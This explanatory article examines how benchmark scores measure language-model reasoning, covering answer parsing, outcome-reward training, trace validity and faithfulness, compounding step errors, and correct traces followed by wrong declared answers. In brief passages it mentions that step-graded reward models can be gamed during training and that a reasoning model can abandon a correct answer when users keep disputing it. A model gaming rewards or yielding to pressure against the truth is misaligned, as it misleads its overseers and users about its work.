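# Benchmark scores as evidence of reasoning in language models, and why correct steps and correct answers come apart

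## What a benchmark score records and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to test and compare AI systems. For a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, the result is usually its final-answer accuracy, the percentage of problems on which its stated answer matches the answer key. Developers publish this score with new models. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that announcements and technical reports routinely present such scores as measures of reasoning, although they often measure only answer accuracy.

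Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct, but a model can reach a wrong answer through sound steps or a right answer through steps full of mistakes. Whether a score is evidence of reasoning therefore depends on how often each of these happens.

### From prompt to percentage

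Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, describe their scoring in enough detail to follow one item all the way through. Their problems concern Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes. A net has places, which hold counters called tokens, and transitions, which move the tokens about: when a transition fires, it removes a set number of tokens from some places and adds a set number to others. A small net that they print to explain the format has two places and one transition. Place p0 starts with two tokens and p1 with none, and each firing takes one token from p0 and puts two into p1. Suppose the question is how few firings it takes to get at least three tokens into p1. One firing gives two tokens and a second gives four, so the answer is 2. (Actual items are much bigger. The easy ones of this type have 53 places on average and need 20 to 50 firings.)

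The evaluator sends the model a prompt with the rules of Petri nets, the net as a list of lines, and the question. The prompt also tells the model to reason first and then end with a line that begins "Final Answer:". A short program, the parser, finds that line in the response and extracts the number or the True or False after it. If the line is missing, the parser takes the last number or truth value that stands on its own in the response. An exact match with the key earns one point and anything else earns zero, and the score is the average over the 1,600 questions at each level of difficulty. Koussios and colleagues state that they do not grade the reasoning or give partial credit. For most of the models, a response can run to 128,000 tokens, but only one integer or truth value from it is scored.

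On the hard questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8% at its highest reasoning-effort setting and 31.3% at the medium one, so a score describes a model at a particular setting. Low scores also need care, because half of the questions are true-or-false, with the two answers equally common, and random guessing would earn about 25% overall. Mistral Large 3 scored 23.8% on the hard set, with roughly 380 correct answers, all on true-or-false questions, and there is no reason to credit any of them to reasoning.

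Exact matching is unreliable when the answer is a phrase, because a correct phrase can take many forms. Evaluators then often use a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and marks it correct or incorrect. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early literacy, instructs its judge to accept differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing and to reject synonyms. The scoring code deletes the reasoning trace before the response reaches the judge, so that a long trace does not obscure the answer. This also prevents the judge from assessing the reasoning, which a judge model could in principle do.

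Scoring rules also differ on what counts as an answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks with 486,620 judge rulings, describes a response in which the model names the right entry from a catalogue of software weaknesses, later contradicts itself, and never settles on an answer. The judge is instructed not to assemble an answer from passing mentions, so it records no answer. The PetriBench fallback rule counts the last number in a text as the answer, whether or not the model had committed to it.

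Some responses yield no extractable answer. Koussios and colleagues count them as wrong, whereas *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them from the calculation. A model that gives 72 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 8 unreadable ones scores 72% if the unreadable ones count as wrong and 78% if they are excluded. The choice hardly mattered in the interface comparison, because extraction worked for 99.9% of responses.

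When a model attempts each item several times, the evaluator has to combine the attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), an intergovernmental group, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that the method affects what the test measures. An average reflects typical performance, and a majority vote rewards consistency. Pass@k gives credit if any one of k attempts is right, so a model has k chances to succeed by luck. The group calls mean accuracy insufficient on its own and recommends that evaluators keep full logs. It also concedes that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test abilities that are easy for a machine to score.

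In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) discusses FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems whose creators say that solving them demands deep theoretical understanding. All the answers are numerical, so the grading covers only the final answer and not the reasoning behind it. Fodor objects that a machine may use some cruder method to solve a problem that would require insight from a human, and a correct number does not show which was used.

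### The same check as a training signal

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers, typically by rewarding correct answers. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has become a standard part of training, according to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026). *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the simplest form of the reward, which is 1 if the extracted answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Benchmarks score each item by the same rule.

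*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, shows how the reward acts on the trace. For each question the model under training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, generated 16 responses. A program checked each answer and added a second reward for correct formatting. DeepSeek did this "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". Each response then received a value relative to its group:

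value = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 responses have the right format. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every correct response gets about +1.73 and every wrong one about −0.58. Training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If one of the four correct responses contains two errors that cancel, it still gets +1.73. A wrong response that was flawless until a slip in its last line gets −0.58, the same as one that was nonsense throughout.

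DeepSeek chose to reward final answers because it had found that models trained to grade responses or individual steps can be gamed in large training runs. It also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. With this training, the model's average accuracy on single attempts at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. But a developer who uses this method trains and tests the model on the same measure, whether the final answer is correct, and nobody directly checks the steps at either stage.

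### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues separate three ways a model can arrive at a right answer. One is memorisation, the near word-for-word retrieval of text from the training data. Their example is a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance". Someone who didn't know the term could hardly work it out from the question, but a model whose training data included the definition need only repeat it.

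They use "comprehension" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to cover associations between words and facts that still hold when the wording changes but involve no chain of deductions. In an item from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right answer.

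Finally, reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer. Both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. In an example from LogiQA, a set of logic questions, a report finds that a special programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, and someone concludes that a similar programme for all children would do the same. The solver has to choose the statement that best exposes the flaw in this argument. The correct answer is that the investigators did not know that many of the children had already received some other education. To find it, the solver must work out what the argument assumes and check each option against that.

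A model can answer this last question correctly without reasoning. A blind guess among the four options succeeds a quarter of the time, and a model that has seen the question with its key can recall the letter. Nwadike and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim about the item when they write that memorisation and comprehension alone cannot answer it. In their own discussion of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, they imagine one model that has seen three school arithmetic problems of a certain kind and another that has seen 10,000. The next problem may take real work for the first model and be a familiar pattern for the second. So the three labels describe how a particular model solved a particular item, and we cannot tell which one applies from the item's text alone.

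Benchmark makers usually use "reasoning" to mean something further, which can be called semantic reasoning. It depends on what the statements in a problem mean and how they relate, regardless of their wording or familiarity. The small Petri net illustrates this. Renaming p0 and p1 or shuffling the lines leaves the answer at 2, but changing one digit, so that each firing puts one token into p1 instead of two, makes it impossible to reach three tokens. A solver that reasons semantically should give the same answer after the renaming and a different one after the digit changes. Fodor cites an older model, BERT, that did roughly the reverse. It relied mostly on superficial cues, such as the words "all" and "some", to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and this shortcut worked on only part of the test.

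Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning in terms of an adaptive search of variable length, but semantic reasoning can take a single step. For example, if no member of a committee voted, and the chair is a member, then the chair did not vote. That conclusion depends entirely on meaning and takes hardly any search to reach.

### Correct answers, valid traces and faithful traces

An answer is correct if it matches the answer key. A trace is valid if every step follows from the problem or earlier steps, and the steps together establish its answer. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

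For the small net, a valid trace would be "one firing gives two tokens, a second gives four, and four is at least three, so the answer is two firings." The trace "p0 starts with two tokens, so the answer is two firings" gives the same answer but is invalid. If p0 had started with five tokens, the same reasoning would have given five, while the right answer would still have been two.

A trace can be valid without being faithful. For example, a model might retrieve the answer from a near-identical net in its training data and then write out the valid derivation. A trace can also be faithful but invalid, as it would be if the model really had read the number off p0 and written exactly that. Yu and colleagues draw a related distinction between a trace that an outsider can check and a trace on which the answer causally depends, and they note that either property can occur without the other. Nwadike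 and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by changing a step on which the answer ought to depend and seeing whether the answer changes too.

They also hold that validity supports claims about reasoning ability more directly than faithfulness does. That seems right if the question is whether a model can produce a sound argument. It is less obviously right for predicting what the model will do on the next problem, since a sound argument that played no part in producing one answer is a poor guide to how the model will find the next.

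A reasoning trace is valid only if every step is correct, whereas step accuracy is the share of individual steps that are correct. Nwadike and colleagues measure step accuracy with a step validity rate, the average share of steps that pass a check, and validity with a verified solution rate, the share of traces in which every step passes. For two ten-step traces, one with no errors and one with a single error, the step validity rate is 95% and the verified solution rate is 50%.

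It is hard to decide how strictly to read "every step", because models try things out and abandon them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained an error but still reached the correct answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not affect the requested answer. The remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. A grader who fails a trace for any false statement would reject all 24, while one who requires only that the trace contain a sound argument for its answer would reject just those two.

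Nwadike and colleagues rank published claims about reasoning by how much of the reasoning they test. A claim based on accuracy alone is Level 0. A paper that also shows reasoning traces without testing them reaches Level 1, and one that verifies the steps reaches Level 2. PetriBench's headline figures are Level 0, though its makers release the raw responses so that others can test more than accuracy.

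### Four cases behind one number

A trace is either valid or invalid, and an answer is either correct or incorrect, so every item falls into one of four cases. The entries below are possible responses to the question about the small net.

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace valid | Two firings give four tokens. Final answer: 2 | Two firings give four tokens. Final answer: 4 |
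| Trace invalid | p0 starts with two tokens. Final answer: 2 | Each firing adds one token to p1, so it takes three. Final answer: 3 |

By the definition above, a valid trace establishes its result, so it can accompany a wrong answer only if the key is wrong or something goes wrong after the last step. The model may declare a different value (here the number of tokens, when the question was about firings), or the parser may extract the wrong one. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring the structure of the arguments in traces, uses the same fourfold division but separates good reasoning from bad differently. It can give a high score to a careful argument from a false premise or to sound reasoning with an arithmetic mistake at the end, both of which are invalid in the sense used here. Of the cases it lists under good reasoning and a wrong answer, correct reasoning followed by the choice of the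 wrong option fits that sense of validity most clearly. Counts of this case from different papers are hard to compare without knowing how each paper defines good reasoning.

Every correct answer comes with a valid trace or an invalid one, so the usual score is a sum of two parts, where P stands for the share of items:

accuracy = P(valid and correct) + P(invalid and correct)

Consider two imaginary models on the same 100 problems.

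| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace, correct answer | 70 | 45 |
| Valid trace, wrong answer | 10 | 0 |
| Invalid trace, correct answer | 2 | 27 |
| Invalid trace, wrong answer | 18 | 28 |
| Final-answer accuracy | 72 | 72 |
| Valid traces | 80 | 45 |

Models A and B would tie on a leaderboard because each answers 72 problems correctly, but A produces a valid trace on 80 problems and B on 45. Valid traces accompany 70 of A's correct answers (97%) and 45 of B's (62.5%).

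Accuracy minus the share of valid traces is P(invalid and correct) − P(valid and wrong). For A this is 2 − 10 = −8 points, so the score understates how often A's steps are sound. For B it is 27 − 0 = +27 points, so the score overstates how often B's steps are sound. The two mismatches can also cancel. If a model had 20 invalid traces with correct answers and 20 valid traces with wrong answers on 100 problems, its accuracy would equal its share of valid traces despite the 40 mismatches.

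A score of 72 out of 100 doesn't show how many of the model's traces are valid. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 100, because any number of the 72 correct answers may have a valid trace, and so may any number of the 28 wrong ones. Estimating accuracy more precisely does not help with this. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and describes ways to estimate the uncertainty of each. For 72 correct answers out of 100, the standard error for the wider population is about 4.5 points. With 10,000 questions it would shrink to about 0.45, but A and B would still be tied if the proportions stayed the same.

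The share of correct answers that are lucky guesses varies from model to model. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about Southeast Asian speech, audited whether the reasons three models gave had any basis in the recording. Of the correct answers, 75.7% had reasons based on the recording, 9.2% had reasons partly based on it, and 15.1% were lucky guesses. Lucky guesses made up 8.7% of correct answers for the most accurate model, 15.0% for the next, and 26.1% for the least accurate. The share of correct answers without a valid reasoning trace may well be higher than these figures, because a trace can start from what the speaker said and still contain errors.

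## How small step errors become large losses in final accuracy

A model can get nearly every step right and still get most long problems wrong. Each step is another chance for an error, and a single error can make the final answer wrong, so a small error rate per step can become a large one per problem.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a problem takes n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. Suppose too that every mistake ruins the answer and that the model never repairs one. It then gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the final answer with probability

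accuracy = p^n

A model with 95% accuracy per step solves 0.95^20, or 36%, of problems that take 20 steps. With 99% accuracy per step, it solves 37% of 100-step problems, and with 99.9% it solves 90% of them.

To find the length at which success falls to one half, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln p = ln 0.5, so

half-success length = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Half-success length |
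|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, the half-success length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the half-success length ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

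A model with high step accuracy can have a low score without using any shortcut. With 95% step accuracy, a model may apply the right method throughout and still fail 64% of 20-step problems. But a low score doesn't show that a model has high step accuracy, because a model that solves 36% of the problems flawlessly and doesn't know how to solve the rest gets the same score. Varying the number of steps helps distinguish the two models. By the formula, the first should score 60% on 10-step problems and 13% on 40-step ones, while the second model's score need not change with length.

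The formula covers only mistakes in the steps, so it leaves out cases where a model states the wrong answer after correct steps or reaches its output limit before finishing.

### Long runs with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they don't have to plan or recall anything from training. Their prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and reports the new total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it only has to execute the steps. In the main experiment, the models had to report the total without writing any reasoning first.

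The researchers tested two families of downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs. A model that reached that point by turn 15 would have a constant accuracy of only about 95.5%.

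Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, even when early mistakes did not count against later turns. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add pairs of numbers. They slowly got worse at keeping a running total of numbers from the prompt, and they did worst when they had to combine the lookup with the running total. A model's accuracy on isolated skills may therefore overestimate p for a task that combines them.

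The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as they added more errors to the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model is more likely to make new mistakes when the text it is given contains its earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

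Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write a long trace before each answer, did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success rather than to continue the pattern of the earlier text, and the set-up deletes their earlier traces, so they work out each turn afresh. Prompting alone did not remove the effect in the Gemma3 models, which still showed it when told to reason step by step. Self-conditioning has therefore been found in some models and settings, but it may not apply to the reasoning models that now top most leaderboards.

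Written reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. When the prompt listed many words at once, large models that answered directly could not get past about six. With reasoning, two models from 2025 went much further at an accuracy of at least 80%: OpenAI's GPT-5 could sum 2,176 words, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet could sum 432. If the formula held, those lengths would correspond to step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would then let one model sum about five times as many words as the other.

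### Errors that come in clusters

Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that mistakes are independent, and for a given step accuracy this raises final accuracy above p^n because the mistakes cluster in fewer runs. Suppose 100 runs of 20 steps each contain 100 mistakes in total, a step accuracy of 95%. About 36 runs would contain no mistakes if the mistakes were independent, but 90 would if all the mistakes fell in the same ten runs.

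If the model doesn't correct its mistakes, a run fails at the first one, and any mistakes that follow from it don't change the result. The share of flawless runs depends only on how accurate the model is when every earlier step was right. In the running-total experiment, this is the condition with an error-free history, where length caused the drop in accuracy. Self-conditioning lowers average step accuracy, but it affects the final answer mainly when the model could otherwise have recovered.

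### Predicted and observed success on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared the formula with the performance of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as file editors and web search. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, sorted by how long a person would need. With three attempts per task and two versions of the agent software, the study included 23,392 runs. With the simpler version, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours.

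Khanal and colleagues treat one of these long tasks as about four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would succeed on 0.758^4, or 33.0%, of long ones. It succeeded on 22.2%. They conclude that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts and attribute this to correlated errors, since an agent with a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it.

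That explanation can't be right as it stands, because under the formula an agent that makes an early mistake fails the task whether or not it sticks with the mistake. Success can fall below 33% only if the later parts of the task are harder even for an agent that has made no mistake so far.

The shortfall is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the short-task rate runs from 67.2% to 84.4%. Raising those limits to the fourth power gives a predicted range of 20% to 51%, which includes the observed 22.2%. Eight of the ten models do better than the same rule predicts.

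| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

Mistral 24B departs most clearly from the formula, with more than twice the predicted rate. Mistral Nemo is better evidence of a shortfall, though on medium-length tasks. If each of these counts as two short tasks, the formula predicts 28.6%, but the model reached only 12.1%.

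Much of the difficulty is in estimating the exponent, the number of steps, because human working time is a poor measure of it. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Average success on tasks of two hours or more was 52.1%, slightly higher than on tasks classed as long. Counting the agent's turns is also unreliable. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) told agents in advance how many turns they had and found that 94% of the solved tasks from four machine-generated datasets needed no more than three, so a turn count under a loose limit partly reflects the model's working habits.

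*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairer comparison. An evaluator runs the same agent on each stage of a task from a correct starting point, multiplies the success rates, and compares the product with the success rate on the whole task. For example, an agent that makes each of four independent repairs with 80% success should complete all four about 41% of the time. A result near 41% needs no further explanation, but 10% would suggest that something about the long run makes the work harder. The paper cites a software benchmark on which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The comparison can show that a gap exists, but finding the cause takes further experiments. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem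 whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### Averages over unlike models

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models complete arithmetic procedures to carry out. A procedure starts from two numbers and defines each new value by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing earlier ones, and the model has to return the last value. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to over a trillion parameters, and none were commercial frontier models.

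An accuracy of 63% over five steps implies about 91% per step. A 95-step procedure is 19 times as long, so the formula predicts 0.63^19, or about 0.015%. The observed 20% is more than a thousand times higher.

This result doesn't refute the formula, because an average over such different models can't test it. If two models both obeyed the formula exactly, one with 95% accuracy on 5-step procedures and the other with 30%, the first would score 38% on 95 steps and the second practically zero. Their average would fall from 62.5% to 19%, which is almost the fall that Panda and colleagues observed. The real models also differed widely. Two had very low accuracy at every length, while six lost more than 55 points. Averaging over easy and hard problems has the same effect, so a benchmark score can fall slowly with length even if errors compound exactly as the formula predicts on every problem.

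Part of the fall in accuracy also comes from missing answers rather than arithmetic errors. The share of responses with a readable answer dropped by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, which could account for up to about 25 of the 43 points lost.

Even in such a uniform task, the steps were not equally hard. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. It dropped by about 24 points when a step could draw on any of the last seven values instead of just the latest one. (The procedures with longer look-back all mixed the four operations, while the simpler set also included procedures with a single operation, so some of the 24 points may be due to the mixing.)

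### Repairing mistakes

If a model gets each step right with probability p and fixes a share r of its mistakes before they affect the answer, its effective step accuracy is p + (1 − p) × r. With 95% step accuracy and four out of five mistakes fixed, effective accuracy is 99%, and the chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

Models repair some of their mistakes, as some of the traces in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* showed, but how often they do so is harder to establish. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and record where the damaging error entered. The median entry point was 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. We can't estimate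 the repair rate from this sample because it includes only failed runs, leaving out every run in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

Asking a model to check its own work does not reliably fix step errors. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total before each addition. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context windows, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the checks.

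### Supplying the intermediate answers

In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for where solutions to university problems go wrong. Their benchmark has 449 science and engineering problems from real courses, with the instructors' solutions. They split each solution into sub-questions with answers and focused on problems that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had failed.

When the model was given one sub-question at a time, along with all the earlier sub-questions and their answers, it got about 80% to 90% of them right. The solutions to the failed text-only problems averaged 10.9 units. At 85% accuracy per unit, the formula gives 17% for an eleven-unit solution, so we should expect the model to fail most of these problems even though it can do most of the steps. Step accuracy could be lower in an unaided attempt, since each sub-question specifies what to work out next. On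 the benchmark as a whole, step accuracy is probably higher, because these were problems the model had already failed.

Gao and colleagues then asked the model for the final answer and varied the help they gave it. Sub-questions with their answers helped more than sub-questions alone, and the difference was largest around the middle of the solution. A single sub-question with its answer helped nearly as much as a long list of sub-questions without answers. They conclude that the model's main difficulty is deriving and retaining correct intermediate results, more than identifying which ones it needs.

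Compounding alone would produce much of this pattern. A model given a list of sub-questions still has to do all eleven steps. If it is also given the answers to the first six, only five steps remain, and at 85% accuracy per step it would get all five right 44% of the time (0.85^5). A single answer from the middle can help as much if the rest of the solution doesn't depend on anything before it. However, an intermediate answer can also hint at the method, and a late one may nearly give away the final result. The experiment does not separate the benefit of these hints from that of having fewer steps left.

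Gemini's solutions to the text-only problems averaged 12.2 units, compared with 10.7 for the instructors'. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra steps create more chances for error. That would follow if each extra step only added risk, but some may be checks that catch mistakes. The averages don't show which effect is larger. In the running-total experiments, though, models that wrote out long traces got much further than those that answered at once.

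## When the steps are right and the answer is wrong

Compounding errors explain wrong answers that follow from a wrong step. But graders sometimes find a wrong answer at the end of a trace in which every step looks right. A valid trace establishes its result, so either the error occurred outside the steps or the steps contain a flaw that the graders missed.

A model can get the steps right and the answer wrong in five ways. Suppose a shop receives 12 boxes of 8 cups each, 5 cups are broken, and the question is how many are intact. The right answer is 12 × 8 − 5 = 91.

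| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The model declares something other than its last result | 96 cups less 5 leaves 91. Final answer: 96 |
| The model misreads a premise | 12 boxes of 6 cups make 72, less 5 leaves 67. Final answer: 67 |
| The steps never reach what the question asked | 12 boxes of 8 cups make 96. Final answer: 96 |
| The checker overlooks an error | 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 + 5 = 101. Final answer: 101. (The checker tests only the arithmetic.) |
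| The answer key is wrong | 96 cups less 5 leaves 91. Final answer: 91. (The key has 81.) |

The trace is valid only where the model gives the wrong value as its answer or the key is wrong. A complete check would find an error in the other three, because one model mistook 8 for 6, one forgot the broken cups and one added them instead of subtracting. If a model works out 91 and then answers 96, the lost point understates its reasoning, because it can solve the problem. The model that forgot the broken cups can multiply, but it didn't solve the problem.

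Misreadings can be hard to spot. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) includes a trace in which a model had to evaluate this expression:

not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False))

The "not" applies to everything after it, which comes to True, so the answer is False. The model evaluated the first half correctly. But when it copied the expression for its next step, it closed a bracket too early, so "not" covered only the first half. The miscopied expression comes to True, and the model gave that as its answer. A checker that looked only at the evaluations would find nothing wrong, because the only mistake is in the copying.

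A trace can also reach the right answer and then move away from it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies this by cutting a trace short at several points and making the model answer at each one. A judge model then compares the full trace with the last cut at which the answer was still correct, and attributes the change to a misperceived image, a calculation error or a logical error. All three are errors in the steps, so these traces are invalid even though they once led to the right answer.

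*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* reports that when users keep disputing a correct answer, a reasoning model can switch to a wrong one even while its trace stays factually correct throughout. Benchmarks that ask each question once would miss this failure.

### The Novel Operator Test

The most detailed evidence of wrong final answers after correct steps comes from the Novel Operator Test, a benchmark from March 2026. It uses Boolean operators, which take two truth values and return one. A truth table defines each operator by listing its result for the four possible input pairs.

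Four of the nine operators, AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN, have their usual names. XOR returns True when exactly one input is True. Another four, BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM, have invented names and less familiar truth tables. BLIF, for example, returns True only when its first input is True and its second is False. The ninth, ZENT, is a control with an invented name and the same truth table as XOR. If a model did well on XOR and badly on ZENT, the name would be the likely cause.

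Each prompt contains the truth table, the values of the variables and a chain to evaluate. A chain's depth is the number of operations in it. In a depth-2 example, A is True, B is False, C is True, and the chain is (A BLIF B) BLIF C. True BLIF False gives True, and True BLIF True gives False, so the answer is False.

A depth-7 chain takes longer but is no harder at any one step. The following chain starts from True and applies ZENT seven times.

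| Step | Value so far | Next input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True |
| 2 | True | True | False |
| 3 | False | True | True |
| 4 | True | False | True |
| 5 | True | False | True |
| 6 | True | True | False |
| 7 | False | True | True |

The correct answer is True. In a reasoning-output dissociation, the model would write all seven lines correctly and then answer False.

The researchers tested five models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, and QwQ-32B from Alibaba. The chains ran from depth 1 to depth 10, usually with 50 chains per operator at each depth. Beyond depth 5, they tested QwQ-32B only at depths 7 and 10.

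### Wrong answers without any working

GPT-4o scored 100% on TARN at depth 1, 36% at depth 2 and 98% at depth 3. The depth 2 score is odd because two steps can't be harder than three, and random guessing would have scored about 50%.

Response length explains most of this. In the standard prompt, the researchers told the models to answer with only "True" or "False". On depth-2 TARN chains, GPT-4o mostly did so, and its responses averaged five tokens. On longer chains, it tended to write out its work despite the instruction. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, its accuracy on 30 depth-2 TARN chains rose from 33% to 100%.

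Llama 3.1 70B did something similar on much longer chains. It got 40% of the depth-9 QUEX chains right, and its wrong answers averaged two tokens while its correct ones averaged 340. Claude Sonnet 4 made 14 errors on DREM at depth 2, each time giving the value AND would have produced, which suggests it fell back on a familiar operator.

The models wrote no steps in these failures, so none of them is a case of right steps and a wrong answer. Final-answer accuracy does not distinguish these failures from the errors Claude Sonnet 4 made at depth 7.

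### Correct chains with the wrong declaration

At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31 of 450 chains incorrectly. According to the researchers' analysis, all seven steps were correct in each of these 31 traces and the last step gave True, but the model then answered False. The traces averaged about 348 tokens. Ten of the errors were on ZENT, eight on IF-THEN, eight on DREM and five on TARN.

Claude's final answers were 93% accurate at this depth, and it had computed the right value even in the chains it got wrong. Compounding errors can't explain those wrong answers, since no step failed. Compounding would also cause more errors on longer chains, but there were fewer. The reported accuracies imply 14 errors at depth 6, 31 at depth 7, 5 at depth 8, and 3 each at depths 9 and 10.

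The pattern also appeared in another experiment, which mixed operators within chains of 3, 5 and 7 steps instead of repeating one. Claude made 19 errors on these chains, and in 17 of them the steps were right but the final answer was wrong.

Claude stopped making these errors when the prompt told it to find the relevant row of the truth table at each step and fill in the result before going on. The researchers tested this on new depth-7 chains with six of the operators. Claude made 34 errors in 300 chains with the standard prompt and none in 300 with the truth-table prompt. In all 34 errors, the trace was correct and ended in True, but Claude declared the answer to be False.

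The researchers also showed the 31 original traces to models in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed. Claude gave the correct value for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30. The right result was therefore clear from the text, and the model that had declared the wrong answer could read it.

The control results are more mixed than the researchers suggest. They conclude that an unfamiliar name does not by itself prevent a model from reasoning, and most models did about equally well on XOR and ZENT at most depths. At depth 7, though, Claude made no errors on 50 XOR chains and ten on 50 ZENT chains. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. Because the study made many comparisons, this gap is somewhat weaker evidence than that figure implies, but the name may have affected how Claude laid out its work or stated its answer.

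### Whether the fault is structural

The researchers attribute the dissociation to autoregressive generation, in which a language model produces text one token at a time, each based on the text before it. They call the fault structural, meaning that it does not come from random variation in the output. Their main evidence is a set of reruns at three settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Claude produced 57 dissociations in 900 attempts at temperature 0, 53 at 0.5 and 51 at 1.0.

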